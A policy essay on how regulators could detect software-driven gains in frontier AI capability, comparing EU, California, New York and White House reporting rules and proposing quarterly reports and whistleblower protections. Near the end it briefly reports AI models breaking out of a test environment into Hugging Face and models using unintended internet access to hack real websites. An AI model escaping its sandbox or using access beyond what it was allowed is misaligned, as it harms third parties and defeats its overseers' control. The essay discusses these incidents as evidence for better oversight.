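Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Under the voluntary Accord, companies should have four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

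The companies have since agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had examined any models.

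The Accord's controls are supposed to monitor capabilities during training and deployment, so they could detect a gain from any source, at any amount of compute. But the findings go to the company's board, and the company doesn't have to share them with the government or the public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

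Federal officials may learn more from a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of June 2, 2026. The framework was still confidential on September 9, when a coalition asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

### Three software gains under each set of rules

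Suppose a large company has already released and reported a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It then does one of three things:

- It trains the model further with reinforcement learning, using another 10^25 FLOP, or 5 percent of the original compute.
- It releases a much better agent scaffold and leaves the model's weights unchanged.
- It discovers a new training method and uses it to build a new model that is as capable as the old one but took only 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

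The table shows which reports the company would owe if it followed the EU's Code of Practice.

| Duty and clause | Recipient and timing | 5% more training | New scaffold | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification, Article 52(1) | European Commission, within two weeks of knowing that the model will meet the threshold | No | No | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 7 | AI Office, by release for a new model; within five business days for an update | Yes, if the change is material | Yes, if the change is material | Yes |
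| California transparency report, section 22757.12(c) | The public, by release | Only if the company calls it a substantial modification | Probably not | No |
| California internal-use summary, section 22757.12(d) | Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Only if the company has assessed the risk from internal use | Only if the company has assessed the risk from internal use | No |
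| New York, RAISE Act | Not in force until January 1, 2027 | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| White House Accord, fourth layer | The company's board committee, with no fixed date | Internal only | Internal only | Internal only |

In the first case, the extra training alone uses as much compute as the EU's threshold for an entire model, but it requires no notification because the Commission already knows about the model. If the original training had instead taken 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, another 5 percent would bring the total to 1.03 × 10^25, and the developer would have two weeks to notify the Commission. The Act's preamble refers to compute used "prior to deployment", as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out, but the Commission tells developers to keep counting throughout a model's lifecycle.

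The new scaffold uses no training compute, so it cannot trigger a training-compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the thresholds in the EU's Act and the revoked US order impose no duties on inference either. However, once a model is over the EU threshold, tools and inference compute can be reasons for a new report under the Code.

In the third case, efficiency rises fivefold, but California requires no report because the new model falls below 10^26 operations. The European Commission would receive a notification listing a fifth as much training compute as the last one. An official who looked only at notifications might conclude that the company was falling behind. The model report would later show that the smaller run had matched the larger one. With both documents, the AI Office could calculate the efficiency gain, but it would still need to ask about distillation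 and synthetic data before crediting the gain to a better method.

### Models that only the developer uses

Most reporting duties begin at release, but a company can benefit from a better model as soon as its own staff start using it. Anthropic, for example, revealed an internal model called Model 2 in its August 2026 risk report, which covered events up to July 15. The public therefore learned about it roughly a month after that date, and possibly much longer after Anthropic first used it.

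According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi's commentary on the document, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, about a month of ordinary progress. But it scored 62.8 percent on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Zvi guesses that Anthropic deliberately did not give Model 2 a broad range of skills. A rule based on the general index alone would probably have missed the gain that mattered most for the company's future progress.

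It is unclear whether the EU's rules cover a model like this. The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, but not to those used for research, development or prototyping before release. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, an unreleased model can count as being on the market if the company relies on it internally to serve its customers. A model that maintains the code behind a chatbot might qualify, while one that only runs AI experiments might not. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are exempt.

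The distinction between models used for research and models used for products makes little sense for detecting software gains. A model that helps researchers find better training methods could speed up progress more than one that fixes bugs in a product, yet the EU has a weaker claim to information about the research model.

California's internal-use summaries come closer to solving this problem, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a company starts using a new model the day after it sends a summary, the state may not hear about it for three months. The simplest improvement would be to require developers to report the date they first use a new leading model internally, whatever its training compute. The date would reveal little about how the company built the model.

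### What should trigger a report

A better rule could require developers to report when a model's scores on agreed tests rise by a set amount. Leading models have been gaining about 15.5 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a five-point threshold would trigger a report about every four months. If the rate of progress doubled, reports would come about every two months, and the shorter interval would be evidence of a trend break.

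A five-point threshold would exclude most noise. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, a new model that is no better than the old one would appear at least five points better only about 4 percent of the time. But Model 2 would not have triggered a report. Legislators could add separate tests for AI research, cybersecurity and biology, and require a report if the score on any one of them rose enough, though each extra test would produce more false alarms.

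A test-based rule would also miss the new training method in the earlier example, because the new model only matches the old one's scores. But the company could now train five such models with the compute it once needed for one, or use the method in a much larger run. A regulator would want to know this before the larger run began.

Requiring developers to report material changes in method would catch a software gain, but the rule depends on how "material" is defined. The safest definition would be based on a measured effect. For example, a company might have to report once its improvements since the last report had together halved the compute needed to reach the same performance. Counting improvements together would stop a company from avoiding a report by splitting a large improvement into small ones.

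Companies could still understate a method's benefit by testing it only at a small scale, where it may help least. The rule should require results at several scales and a projection for the company's next full run.

Changes in inference budget need a separate trigger, perhaps a fourfold rise in the most compute that a company lets a model use on one task. Cloud companies already measure much of this compute use. Ansari finds that 15 of the 20 methods he examined for monitoring or controlling the use of trained models rely on technology already in commercial use. But these methods work only if the company running the model cooperates. A company that hides its internal use of a model could also hide the model's inference compute.

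Reports on a fixed calendar leave much less room for argument, because every company has to report every three months and nobody needs to decide whether a change was important. However, a gain that arrives just after one report stays hidden until the next.

The best design would probably combine a short quarterly report with earlier notice of unusually large changes. The quarterly report could give the company's best scores on the agreed tests, the compute behind each leading model, the largest inference budget, the estimated efficiency gain since the last report, and the date each new model entered internal use. With these figures, a regulator could start to judge whether capability had jumped and whether software caused it.

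Once a government knows about a gain, it must still decide how to respond. IFP, a think tank in Washington, suggests setting thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from that research to safety work or to products that spread existing capabilities. This policy would need prompt reports, but it would also give companies a stronger motive to stay just below the thresholds.

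### Protecting trade secrets

Developers can fairly object that a description of a successful training method would be valuable to competitors and thieves. A regulator can avoid much of this problem by asking only for the size of the gain. A developer could report that its methods now need 2.3 times less compute than in March without revealing how it achieved this. But a competitor that learned of a tenfold gain would still know there was a better method to look for.

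In June 2025, METR proposed that companies share more about their training processes and the capabilities of their internal models, even if they never release those models. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a machine-written summary, METR acknowledged the danger of leaks and suggested several levels of disclosure. Some information could go only to government bodies, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. METR has since published another proposal, for informing the public about loss-of-control risks from frontier AI development.

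This approach could work well for software gains. The regulator would receive the measured gain immediately, while an auditor inside the company inspected the experiments behind it. The public might at first see only the test scores and the date of first internal use, then the efficiency figure six months later. METR's earlier *AI Action Plan comment* urged the US government to measure how far leading companies had automated their research and to prepare to require reports on large training runs and deployments.

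### Employees who report concerns

A company could underreport a gain by choosing a convenient test or calling a major change routine. Outsiders would struggle to notice this, but employees could notice it more easily. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that companies should disclose their policies for managing dangerous capabilities and give whistleblowers much stronger protection, so that the public has some assurance that companies follow those policies.

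SB 53 protects employees who tell the authorities about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. But these protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher may be the first to know that a new method is five times as efficient but may not be covered.

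If no rule requires the company to report the gain, an employee who reveals it cannot point to a violation and may just have leaked a trade secret. The EU's AI Office has a confidential whistleblower tool, but 高 describes it as a way to report possible violations inside AI companies, so it has the same limitation. A clear reporting duty would therefore help employees as well as regulators, particularly if whistleblower protection covered anyone who worked on training or testing models.

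### The case against new duties

Companies already publish a surprising amount voluntarily. Kaplan disclosed the compute range of most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and OpenAI released years of loss figures. Zvi was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but now praises the August report for revealing a lot that the company didn't have to disclose. If the law specified exactly what to report, company lawyers might reasonably advise publishing only that.

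Mandatory reporting could also discourage companies from looking for gains. A developer that never tests its model with a better scaffold has no rise in scores to report. METR recognised this risk in its 2025 proposal. Requiring tests by outsiders would reduce the risk but add to the work.

That work could be considerable. Anthropic's August risk report runs to 186 pages, and producing something similar after every small improvement would be unreasonable. Large developers could far more easily report a few pages of figures each quarter, since they already measure most of them for their own purposes. Companies can also reuse material across jurisdictions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), for example, draws on both the EU's Code and SB 53.

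Regulators may not have enough expert staff to use the reports they receive, and reporting duties don't guarantee that regulators will hear about the most important events. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The AI Office's enforcement powers didn't begin until August, so this is weak evidence that reporting duties fail, but it suggests that officials will need to ask questions as well as wait for documents.

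A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. Anthropic ran an evaluation in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents where they hacked real websites. Zvi notes that the company discovered this only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI. A new capability that appeared during such a run could have gone unreported without anyone acting dishonestly.

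These are good reasons to keep a new duty short and limit it to the largest developers, but voluntary disclosure is still not an adequate substitute. A company can choose when to publish and how to describe its results, as Anthropic did when it left its estimate of almost a doubling out of the public August report. A fixed quarterly form with a space for that estimate would have made the omission much harder.
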